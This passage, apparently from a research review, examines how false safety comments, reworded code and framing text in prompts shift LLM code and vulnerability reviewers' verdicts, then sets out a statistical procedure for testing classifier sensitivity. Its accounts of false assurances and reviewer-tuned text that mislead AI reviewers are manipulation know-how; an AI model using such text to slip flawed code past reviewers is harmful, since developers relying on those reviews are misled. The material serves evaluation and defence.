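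The gains from renaming may be inflated too. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska created up to two edited versions of each program and report the share of distinct programs that a model solved. If solving either version was enough, a model had two chances at the edited program and one at the original. Gemini 3's loss remains unexplained either way. Counting only the programs to which an edit applies, and giving each version the same number of attempts, would settle both questions.

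### Judges in late 2026

Newer models are much better at judging short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested six of the cheaper current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 1,036 Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. This gives a *d*′ of about 3.6, compared with 1.35 for GPT-4o in the earlier experiment. Not all of the improvement is due to the models, because the two experiments used different programs, and a fault planted in a short function may be easier to find than a contestant's own mistake.

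Some of the models' apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Farrag found that 79 programs labelled correct failed on valid inputs, often because of problems such as integer overflow. With corrected labels, the models rejected only 3.7% of correct programs. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so the accepted programs may still contain undetected defects.

The judges still rejected more correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. The rejection rate rose from 10.6% to 16.0%, or from 3.7% to 5.9% with corrected labels. Acceptance of faulty programs barely changed. Of 2,537 paired verdicts on programs labelled correct, 158 changed from accept to reject and 22 from reject to accept, a flip rate of 7.1%. When the same request was run twice, 2.6% of verdicts changed. That 2.6% includes verdicts on faulty programs, on which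 the models were more consistently right, so it probably understates the noise for correct programs.

Farrag varied the prompt but not the comments or names, so the experiment cannot show how far a comment declaring the code correct would move these models. A judge that is better at telling correct code from faulty code would make fewer extra errors after a shift of the same size. If such a comment moved the threshold for accepting code as far as it did for GPT-4o in C++, a judge that accepts 1% of faulty programs would accept about 2%, or about 5% with the larger shift found in Llama 3.1 70B.

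## Comments in vulnerability review

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, for example by entering database commands into a login form. A comment that calls the code safe does not remove the flaw, so it should not change a reviewer's verdict unless it truthfully describes a protection elsewhere in the program.

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested whether comments make models miss flaws in code. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and made versions that differed only in their comments. Every program had five versions: one with no comments, one with accurate comments that warned of the flaw, one with neutral comments, one with comments that misdescribed the code, and one with false assurances that someone had already dealt with the security risk. The first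 30 programs also had three versions with more elaborate kinds of false assurance.

Five commercial models judged the programs under all eight conditions, while three open models judged only the bare programs and those with false assurances. An answer counted as a detection if it contained at least one keyword chosen in advance for that program's flaw.

False assurances in comments changed detection by between −4.1 and +5.0 percentage points, depending on the model. None of the changes was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.21, and the usual threshold is 0.05). Thornton concludes that comments are a small threat compared with the flaws that models miss anyway, such as those that depend on the timing of events.

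The average detection rate across the five commercial models was 93.0% without comments, 93.4% with neutral comments, 92.6% with false assurances and 91.2% with comments that misdescribed the code. All five models did worse with the misdescriptions than with neutral comments. The differences were only 1 to 4 points, and Thornton reports no significance test for them. But Moon and colleagues found a similar pattern for correctness, where a false description reduced a judge's ability to tell correct code from incorrect code more than a claim that the code was right.

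### Flips behind the stable averages

Thornton also published the number of verdicts that changed in each direction when false assurances were added to bare code. Adding the two directions together gives a much less stable picture:

| Model | Newly missed | Newly caught | Verdicts changed | Net change in detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 100 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 99 | −1 |
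| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 8 of 99 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 | 5 | 6 of 100 | +4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 5 | 2 | 7 of 75 | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 11 | 23 of 100 | −1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 12 | 22 of 100 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 12 | 17 | 29 of 100 | +5 |

Llama's detection rate fell by one point, but 23 of its 100 verdicts changed. The other two open models changed 22 and 29 verdicts, and their detection rates rose by 2 and 5 points. (The paper's text gives 10 to 17 changes for the open models, but that range counts changes in only one direction at a time.) Changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so a developer who saw only the averages would underestimate the effect of the comments.

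Some of these flips may have been run-to-run noise, but each model judged each version only once, so there is no way to tell how many. Thornton argues that repeated runs were unnecessary because leading models are nearly deterministic at the low temperature used, but the study has no repeated runs to confirm this. The argument also doesn't cover the open models, which account for 74 of the 101 flips.

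If Llama changes 23% of its verdicts when rerun on the same input, the comments may have had no effect, and a majority vote over several runs would make its verdicts more consistent. If its noise is closer to the 2.6% that Farrag measured in newer models, the comments changed about a fifth of its verdicts, and the majority verdict would still depend on the comment.

Three commercial models missed an authorization flaw in the same Java program once it contained a false assurance, which hints at a real effect. If all programs were equally likely to flip, chance alone would rarely put three of the 14 new misses on one program. But programs are not equally likely to flip, because one that is close to the threshold for several models will flip by chance more often.

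### How large an effect the test could miss

Thornton used McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. Even a five-point fall from five new misses and no new catches would not have been significant (p = 0.063). Claude Opus 4.6 had one flip and GPT-5.2 had five, so neither result could have been significant, whichever way the flips went.

For the open models, many verdicts flipped in opposite directions, which makes a real change harder to establish. With 23 flips, Llama would have needed at least 17 new misses against 6 new catches, a net fall of 11 points, to show a real decline. Thornton estimates that the design had about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, but this assumes a looser significance threshold of 0.10 and no flips in the other direction.

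The eight models together provide stronger evidence, with 48 new misses and 53 new catches in 773 pairs of verdicts. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall change would be about −2 to +3 points. The true interval is wider because the models judged the same programs, but a general fall of five points or more on this test set seems unlikely. A fall of that size in any one model remains possible.

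The test set favoured stable verdicts. Its programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, whereas real code is longer and often depends on other files. Conventional static analysis tools could detect every flaw. The commercial models caught 89% to 96% of the flaws in code without comments, which suggests that few programs were close to the models' thresholds for reporting a flaw.

Keyword scoring may also have hidden some harm. A comment that denies a flaw may name it, so a model that believes the comment and repeats it can be credited with detecting the flaw. Bare code has no comment to repeat, so this error would not cancel out between the two versions, although Thornton argues that any scoring error does because both use the same keywords. Thornton manually checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments and found one such false credit, but a sample this small is compatible with a rate of up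 to about 20%.

The keyword list probably missed some correct answers too. Even when a comment warned of the flaw, the commercial models were scored as missing it in 4% to 8% of programs. They either dismissed a true warning or described the flaw in words that were not on the list.

The most serious gap, as in Cloudflare's experiment, is the absence of safe code. Without safe code for comparison, a high detection rate can mean little. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 247 real files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed them. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files and 88.0% of the fixed ones. Some of the fixed files may have had other flaws, since half were longer than about 700 lines. But when the researchers checked the explanations for the vulnerable files, 46% of Opus 4.5's pointed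 to something other than the known flaw, the lowest share among the six models.

### The elaborate comments and the wrong baseline

The three elaborate kinds of false assurance at first appeared to improve detection by 2 to 11 points. The apparent gain came from comparing results on 30 programs with the baseline for all 100. The 30 were the first in the list, and by Thornton's count none was in Java, the language in which the models missed the most flaws.

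GPT-5.2, for instance, caught 100% of the flaws in the 30 programs tested with elaborate comments, both with those comments and with none. The apparent gain of 7 points came from comparing its result on those 30 programs with its 93% on the full set of bare programs. Thornton points out this error and concludes that elaborate comments worked no better than simple ones. The corrected comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a fall would have been statistically significant only with at least six new misses in the 30 programs, or 20 points.

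The correction also conflicts with another table in the same paper. According to the baselines for the 30 programs, the five commercial models had only three misses in total. But a list of the hardest programs includes three of these 30, each reportedly missed by three or four of the five models without comments, for a total of ten misses. One of the three is listed as a Java program. If the list is right, the baseline for the 30 programs was at most 93.3%, almost the same as for the full set. An easier subset would then not explain the apparent improvement, and repeated keywords could be part of the explanation.

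### Statements outside the code

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, report much larger effects from text in the prompt. They left the code unchanged and varied the description of its author, the way the task was presented, or the reported result of an earlier security check. Each had a reassuring and an alarming version, in two wordings.

Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, the repaired version of each, and 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python functions. Of the 144 differences in detection between the alarming and reassuring versions, 133 were statistically significant.

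The table shows results on the C and C++ functions for five of the models, using the first wording. Each cell gives the detection rate with the alarming version minus the rate with the reassuring one, in percentage points, followed by the same difference for false alarms. For the task, the prompt stressed either the harm of missing a vulnerability or the benefit of letting safe code through.

| Model | Author | Task | Earlier check |
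|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 / +16.1 | +19.8 / +23.1 | +25.4 / +20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |

Because this test set included repaired functions, it shows whether the added text changed the models' threshold for flagging code or their ability to tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together, almost point for point (a correlation of 0.965 across all models and wordings), so the text shifted the threshold. The models' ability to tell the functions apart was very low and stayed about the same. Between 49% and 55% of the functions they flagged were actually vulnerable, and random flagging would give 50%.

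The experiment with fixed files shows the same pattern. When the prompt asserted that a specific type of vulnerability was absent, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, and the share of fixed files it flagged fell from 96.8% to 2.0%. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, and the share of fixed files it flagged fell from 88.0% to 71.2%. Even without the assertion, neither model was good at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones.

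Shahriar and colleagues call these effects cognitive biases, but some of them may be sensible. A reviewer who believes that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag any function with more than a 10% chance of being vulnerable. A prompt that stresses the harm of one kind of error is, in effect, an instruction about where to set that threshold. A report that an earlier check found a problem is also evidence, so by Bayes' rule a reviewer should give a higher score to any function that comes with such a report, even if the function is in fact safe.

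Shahriar and colleagues reply that such a report should lead to closer inspection, and that inspecting safe code more closely would not produce more false alarms. This is true of a reviewer who can settle the matter by reading the code, but these models mostly could not. Shahriar and colleagues have stronger evidence in the models' explanations. The favourable description of the author made GPT-5.2 more likely to report a vulnerability, and it flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed under both other conditions. It identified the actual flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more, and reported the wrong problem in the other five, so the higher detection rate is of little use to the person who has to fix the code.

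In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate differed by less than one point between the two descriptions of the author. But the model caught 12 vulnerabilities only with the less favourable description and 15 only with the more favourable one. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out, although noise would also produce a nearly even split.

They repeated the experiment three times on a smaller set of 180 vulnerable and 180 safe functions, and most of the differences persisted. The differences in detection had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points across repeats, which they describe as small. For 180 functions, though, this implies that roughly a fifth of individual verdicts changed between identical runs, assuming that chance changes in different functions are independent. Claude's differences for the author were among the five that could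 not be distinguished from zero in the repeats. Noise cannot explain the large differences in the table, but it could explain Claude's 27 opposite flips.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences between the models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both experiments tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Part of it comes from what each experiment compared. Thornton compared reassurance with no comment, while Shahriar and colleagues' main figures compare reassurance with alarm and so combine two shifts from neutral. For Mistral Small 3, an open model, the 23.5-point gap for the author consisted of a fall of 17.5 points below the neutral prompt and a rise of 6 points above it.

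The closest equivalent to Thornton's false assurances is the comparison between the neutral prompt and a report that an earlier check had found the code safe. The two experiments agree for GPT-5.2, whose detection rate changed by one point or less in both, but not for Llama. Thornton's false assurances lowered Llama's detection rate by only one point, whereas the reassuring report accounted for most of a gap that averaged 31 points over the two wordings.

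Where the text appeared could explain this difference. Thornton's assurances were comments inside the code under review, while the reports were part of the prompt that set the task. Developers train models to give more weight to instructions than to the material under review. Shahriar and colleagues cite Thornton as evidence that current models resist misleading comments, but the null result does not support so strong a conclusion.

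The difficulty of the code probably mattered as well. In Shahriar and colleagues' data, the author's description changed detection by an average of 17.0 points for types of vulnerability that require reasoning about a program's state, such as the use of memory after its release, and by 8.6 points for types with a recognisable pattern in the text. Models also caught more of the second kind under the neutral prompt, so their verdicts on it were presumably further from the threshold. Thornton's programs resemble the second kind, which would make the effect smaller but not remove it.

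Finally, the two experiments defined detection differently. Shahriar and colleagues accepted any verdict of "vulnerable" on a vulnerable function, whatever reason the model gave, while Thornton required a keyword for the specific flaw. If added text mainly changes how often a model raises vague or mistaken concerns, the first method will show a large change and the second a small one.

No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations by putting the same statement in a comment and in the prompt for the same vulnerable and safe functions. The null result also applies only to comments written in advance. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that text refined against a known reviewer had much larger effects than fixed text.

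### Trivial edits in 2023 and agents in 2026

Concern about small edits in vulnerability review goes back to an earlier generation of models. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SecLLMHolmes test suite. One part applied seven trivial edits, including extra spaces, random names and comments containing random code, to 12 short programs. These comments make no claim about safety, so they test the effect of a comment's presence alone.

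For the five best models, each with three prompts, the comments turned a right answer into a wrong one in 12 of 180 cases. Each of the other six edits did so in 7 to 11 cases. Ullah and colleagues did not count wrong answers that became right, so readers cannot calculate a flip rate or a net change from their figures.

GPT-4's answers also varied between identical runs. Even at temperature 0, it judged one unchanged vulnerable program correctly in only two to eight of ten runs under four of the six prompts tested, so some of the recorded errors would probably have occurred without any edit.

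Edits that suggested a verdict had larger effects in some models. When a function's name labeled it as safe, three of the five models switched from right to wrong answers on 8 or 9 of 12 programs under the simplest prompt. GPT-3.5 did so on one program and GPT-4 on none.

Models in late 2026 often work as agents that explore a whole codebase and run programs. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a program's code and asked for an input that would crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. An agent can't succeed at this by flagging code more readily, so a lower success rate means a loss of ability, not a threshold shift.

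The researchers collected 21 common kinds of edit from real projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and checked that the edited programs still passed their tests and contained the vulnerability. Across models including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, average success fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on the edited code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 63.3% to 36.8%, and the gap changed by at most two points when the agent had nine attempts at each task instead of one.

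The drop may overstate the effect of an ordinary edit, because Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form. An edit could easily make such a task harder but had less room to make it easier. Unlike comments, these edits also reorganised the code, which can make a flaw harder to trace through the program.

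## How to test a classifier for sensitivity

Several of the experiments above leave open a question that a simple control would have answered. Thornton's averages were stable but hid flips in individual verdicts, and nobody can separate those flips from noise. Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts. A small team can control for noise and include harmless files when it tests its own classifier. It needs a few hundred files, a script that calls the model, and a statistical test that takes one line of code.

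### Checking relations instead of answers

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the correct output, which is impossible when nobody knows the correct output. Testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, a method from 1998, avoids it by checking whether outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. A tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and compares the outputs. For example, if a model *f* labels the sentiment of a sentence *x*₁, and replacing a word with a synonym gives *x*₂, the label should stay the same, so *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the method with language models.

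The two requirements given earlier for a sound detector are both relations of this kind. Its verdict should stay the same when the true label does, and change when the label changes. If a detector violates either requirement, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. A team can test the first requirement on any code it has, because testing with behaviour-preserving edits needs no labels.

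Passing such a test is weaker evidence. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 relations for tasks such as question answering. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. In about 11%, the relation failed even though the original answer was right, so a labelled test of the original input alone would have missed the problem.

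Overall, the relation failed in 18% of tests. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were genuine faults in the model. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little.

Noise also contributed. One of the 36 relations left the input unchanged, yet the outputs still differed in 10% of its tests, compared with 17% for paraphrased inputs. Noise could account for more than half of the apparent effect of paraphrasing, although the mix of tasks differed slightly. Cho and colleagues conclude that random variation is not a major concern, because 62% of the violations recurred in most of ten runs, but only 28% recurred in all ten.

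### The procedure

1. Collect at least 100 malicious and 100 harmless files whose labels the team trusts.
2. Fix the model version, the prompt, the settings and the rule for reading the label, and record them all.
3. Submit every unchanged file at least twice to measure run-to-run noise.
4. Make edited versions of each file, one kind of edit at a time, and confirm that its behaviour is the same. Include a neutral comment as a control for any comment that makes a claim.
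5. Add pairs of files whose behaviour differs, so that the verdict should change.
6. Submit all the versions in random order, so that a busy hour on the server does not affect only one of them.
7. Compare the verdicts file by file, keeping malicious and harmless files separate.

The test files should resemble those the classifier is used on, including large and borderline ones, because almost any classifier will look stable if they are all obvious malware.

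The recorded settings should include the amount of reasoning, how files that are too long are handled, and the number of retries after an error. Some providers offer a general model name that they can later point to a newer version, so the team should use the name of a specific version where one exists.

### Making edits and confirming what they do

Ready-made edits need checking, because a classifier may be right to change its verdict if an edit changes what the code does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 transformations in 28 publications, all supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. They implemented 39 of these, from four publications that shared their code, and inspected up to 20 edited functions for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

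For comments, a team can check the edit without running anything. In Python, this function compares the parsed structure of two versions, which leaves out comments and spacing:

```python
import ast

def same_structure(a, b):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(a)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(b))
```

Renaming changes only the names in the parsed structure, so the team can replace them with the same placeholders in both versions before comparing the two. If an edit rewrites loops or moves code between functions, the team has to compile and test both versions. Running malware requires an isolated machine, so a team without one should use only edits it can check without running the code.

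Tools can produce some of these edits. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) introduces *CodeCocoon*, which renames identifiers and restructures Java code, using only edits that people had rated as natural. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) organises 51 kinds of edit into a framework and tests them on 14 programs that detect duplicated code. The damage depended on the kind of edit and how heavily it was applied, but the number of edits and the growth of the code did not determine it. Edits constructed differently exposed different errors, even when their number and locations were the same. A test that only renames identifiers, however many times, can therefore miss errors that other kinds of edit would expose.

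A team that needs pairs of code samples whose behaviour differs can use a function before and after a security fix, or a package's last clean release and the release an attacker compromised. Risse and Böhme published 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and the other half their repaired versions. The useful score is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right, because a classifier that flags everything gets zero.

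If the team later adjusts the classifier to withstand certain edits, it should test the adjusted classifier with different ones. Risse and Böhme found that training detectors on edited code restored about two-thirds of the lost performance when the test used the same kind of edit, but lowered performance when the test used another kind.

### Why identical inputs get different answers

A model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most probable next token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

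Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the order varies. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model chooses.

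The company asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that use the same order of operations for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a set of requests to a smaller model. Software for running models has begun to adopt such kernels, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem, because a seed controls only the random sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

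Changing the batch size can change a model's most probable token when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same text through a small Qwen model, both on its own and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions (0.19%). All 62 were among the 4.3% of predictions in which the two leading tokens were closest.

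That rate matters little for a classifier that writes only a label, but a long answer has many places where the output can change. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on mathematics problems, 53.8% of the written solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Many of those differences presumably did not change the final answer, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of processors.

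Reruns to measure noise should use real files and the same service that the classifier uses in production, at different times of day. Other conditions can easily give misleading results. In one of the models that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, changing the batch size changed more than half of the scores for 256-token inputs and none for 512-token inputs. A rerun on an idle machine may also show no noise, because the batch size never changes.

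The amount of noise also depends on the settings. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmful requests and found that the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) repeated a test 31 times at temperature 0 and found that GPT-4o's accuracy varied slightly, while three open models gave the same results every time.

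### Flip rate and net change

Suppose a team submits 100 malicious files, then submits them again with an added comment. The figures are invented.

| | Caught with comment | Missed with comment |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without comment | 76 | 9 |
| Missed without comment | 2 | 13 |

Let *b* be the number of files that went from caught to missed, *c* the number that went the other way, and *N* the number of files. Then:

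flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *N* = 11%

net change = (*c* − *b*) / *N* = −7 percentage points

Detection fell from 85% to 78%. McNemar's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. If the comment had no tendency to push verdicts either way, each of the 11 flips would be like a coin toss. The probability of two or fewer heads in 11 tosses is (1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048, or 0.033. Doubling this, to include results equally lopsided in the other direction, gives *p* = 0.065. In general, with *n* = *b* + *c* flips and *m* as the smaller of *b* and *c*:

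*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and a result above 1 counts as 1. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), an evaluation of a Yiddish language model, calculates the test with Python's SciPy library. For this example, the call is `scipy.stats.binomtest(2, 11, 0.5).pvalue`. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an approximation for 25 or more flips, but a computer can easily calculate the exact value for any test of this size.

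The 7-point fall is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but this does not show that the comment is harmless. With 300 files and the same rates, 27 files would go from caught to missed and 6 from missed to caught. The net change would still be −7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −11 to −3, but *p* would be about 0.0003.

### How many files to use

The test excludes the 89 files whose verdicts stayed the same, so its result depends on how many verdicts flipped and how unevenly the flips split between the two directions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, of which eight changed one way and one the other. The *p*-value is 0.039, lower than for the 100 malicious files.

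A team can estimate the number of files it needs before it starts. Let *ψ* be the flip rate it expects and *δ* the net change it wants to detect, both as fractions. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a standard formula gives:

*N* = (1.96√*ψ* + 0.84√(*ψ* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

With *ψ* = 0.11 and *δ* = 0.07, this is about 174 malicious files, and the exact test needs slightly more. Comparing two versions of the same files takes far fewer files than comparing two separate collections, because each file serves as its own control. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, at the median of 40 model comparisons, the unpaired method needed 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

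Finding no flips in 100 independent files is still compatible with a true flip rate of nearly 3%, because at a rate of 3% a sample that size would contain no flips about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). Finding none in 300 is compatible with a rate of about 1%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs on the same files reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so running a classifier five times on 100 files is no substitute for testing it on more files.

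### Separating the edit from noise

If 4% of the files flip when the team submits the same input twice, the comment accounts for only about 7 of the 11 percentage points in the flip rate. This subtraction is approximate because noise can also hide a real flip, and both rates are uncertain. Four flips in 100 files are compatible with a true noise rate from about 1% to 10%.

McNemar's test remains valid when verdicts are noisy. As *Instability Floors* (2026) explains, if an edit has no effect on a file, noise is equally likely to flip the file's verdict in either direction. The test therefore works even with one run per version, but it detects only a net change in verdicts.

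A team can use the same test to detect effects in opposite directions that cancel out, by comparing the flips after an edit with the flips in a rerun. Each file needs an original run, a rerun and an edited run. If the edit has no effect, the edited run is equivalent to another rerun and should disagree with the original equally often. Suppose 10 of 100 files flip only in the edited run, three only in the rerun, and one in both, which matches the rates of 11% and 4%. For 10 against 3, *p* is 0.09, so the 7-point difference could be chance. With 300 files and the same rates, the counts would be 30 and 9, and *p* would be about 0.001.

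The team should repeat the analysis on the harmless files, so that it can tell a threshold shift from a loss of discrimination.

### Measures for many versions

A flip rate compares two versions. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define two measures for larger numbers of rephrased prompts. For one file, let *p*(*y*) be the average probability of label *y* over all the rephrasings, and let *K* be the number of labels. If the model returns only labels, *p*(*y*) is the share of rephrasings that gave *y*. Sensitivity is:

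*S* = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*) / ln *K*

When calculated from returned labels, sensitivity is 0 if every rephrasing gives the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. If 24 of 30 rephrasings give "malicious" and six give "benign", sensitivity is 0.72. One different label among 30 gives 0.21, so sensitivity is not the percentage of labels that flip.

Consistency compares two files, *x* and *x*′, that belong to the same true class:

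consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ₓ(*y*) − *p*ₓ′(*y*)|

If the classifier labels one malicious file "malicious" under 80% of the rephrasings and another under 30%, their consistency is 0.5. Overall consistency is the average over pairs of files. High sensitivity with high consistency suggests that a rewording affects the whole class in the same way, so improving the prompt may help. If consistency is low, the effect of rewording varies between files, which is harder to correct. A classifier that always answers "benign" gets the best possible score on both measures, so they are only meaningful alongside accuracy.

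Measuring sensitivity requires no labels, and the files with the highest sensitivity show where a prompt is unclear. In one of Errica and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 sorted questions by the type of answer they required. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates. The researchers added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, and the share of correct answers to those ten questions rose from 51% to 86% across 30 rephrasings. They measured this gain on the same questions they had used to find the fix, so it may be smaller on new ones.

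Research papers use the word "sensitivity" in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues use it to mean how much a model's output changes when the code's behaviour changes, so a high value is good. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) measures how much rewording a prompt changes the log probability of the same response, averaged per token. This index can detect a shift before any verdict flips, but calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities.

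Worst-case accuracy is the share of files that a classifier judges correctly in every version. It can be much lower than accuracy on the worst single version. If a classifier misses 10 of 100 files in one version and 10 different files in another, its accuracy is 90% on each version but its worst-case accuracy is 80%. Random errors also lower worst-case accuracy. A classifier with a 2% chance of a random error on each run would get all of five identical runs right only about 90% of the time. The proper baseline for worst-case accuracy over five edited versions is therefore worst-case accuracy over five runs of the original.

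### Versions of one file are not independent

If a team makes five edited versions of each of 100 files, it has 500 comparisons but only 100 files. Suppose the same 11 files flip in all five versions, 9 in one direction and 2 in the other. The extra versions add no information about how many files are vulnerable to such edits, but a test that treats the comparisons as independent would count 45 flips in one direction and 10 in the other. The *p*-value would fall from 0.065 to about 0.000002.

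One solution is to reduce each file to a single result, such as the majority verdict over its edited versions. Another is to use a bootstrap, which draws many random samples of files with replacement and measures how much the net change varies between them. *FutureBench* (2026), a study of how models handle false statements, used a bootstrap with 5,000 resamples of its items. If files have several versions, drawing a file has to include all of its versions. The team should also group nearly identical samples from one malware family and draw them together.

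Testing each kind of edit separately avoids the problem, but more tests produce more chance findings. *LLMAdBench* (2026) corrects for this with the Holm procedure, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. With five kinds of edit, the earlier *p*-value of 0.0003 becomes about 0.0016 and remains significant. A team can also choose one main comparison before seeing any results, as *FutureBench* did, and treat the others as exploratory.

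### Refusals and malformed answers

Some answers contain no usable verdict because the model refuses, runs out of space or writes something the software can't read. Dropping these answers can hide a serious failure. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 malicious files and misses the other 10, but after an edit it catches 80, misses 10 and refuses to judge 10. Among the usable answers, the detection rate only falls from 90% to 89%. But if the production system lets a file through when there is no verdict, it now stops only 80% of the malicious files.

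The team should therefore count "no verdict" as a third outcome, as Errica and colleagues did with an extra label for invalid answers. It can then calculate its detection rate according to whether its own system passes files without a verdict, blocks them or sends them to a person. It is also worth reading a sample of these answers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* sorted answers outside the permitted list into partial matches, abstentions and wrong answers, and only some of these call for a change in the software.

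### Published routines and retesting

*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) measured noise by running every combination of six models, three prompts and 428 reports of software problems three times. The researchers calculated the share of reports that received the same label in all three runs, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. They also used Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test to more than two runs. Cochran's Q detects differences in overall accuracy, which identical inputs should not produce, so a non-significant result gives little information about how many individual labels changed.

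Inconsistency figures depend on the number of runs. *LLM4Trust* (2026) ran each item five times and counted it as inconsistent if any answer differed. With two labels and a 4% flip rate between any two runs, about 10% of items would count as inconsistent by that measure if all items were equally noisy, so it is not directly comparable with a flip rate.

A new model version needs a new sensitivity test, even if it is more accurate overall. In Errica and colleagues' experiments, the same simple prompts on one language task gave an average sensitivity of 0.018 with Llama 3 and 0.203 with Mixtral. Changes to the prompt, the settings or the way the software shortens long files can also change sensitivity. Cho and colleagues suggest running metamorphic tests automatically after each change and checking whether the failure rate has risen significantly. Their tool for language tasks, LLMorph, is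 publicly available.

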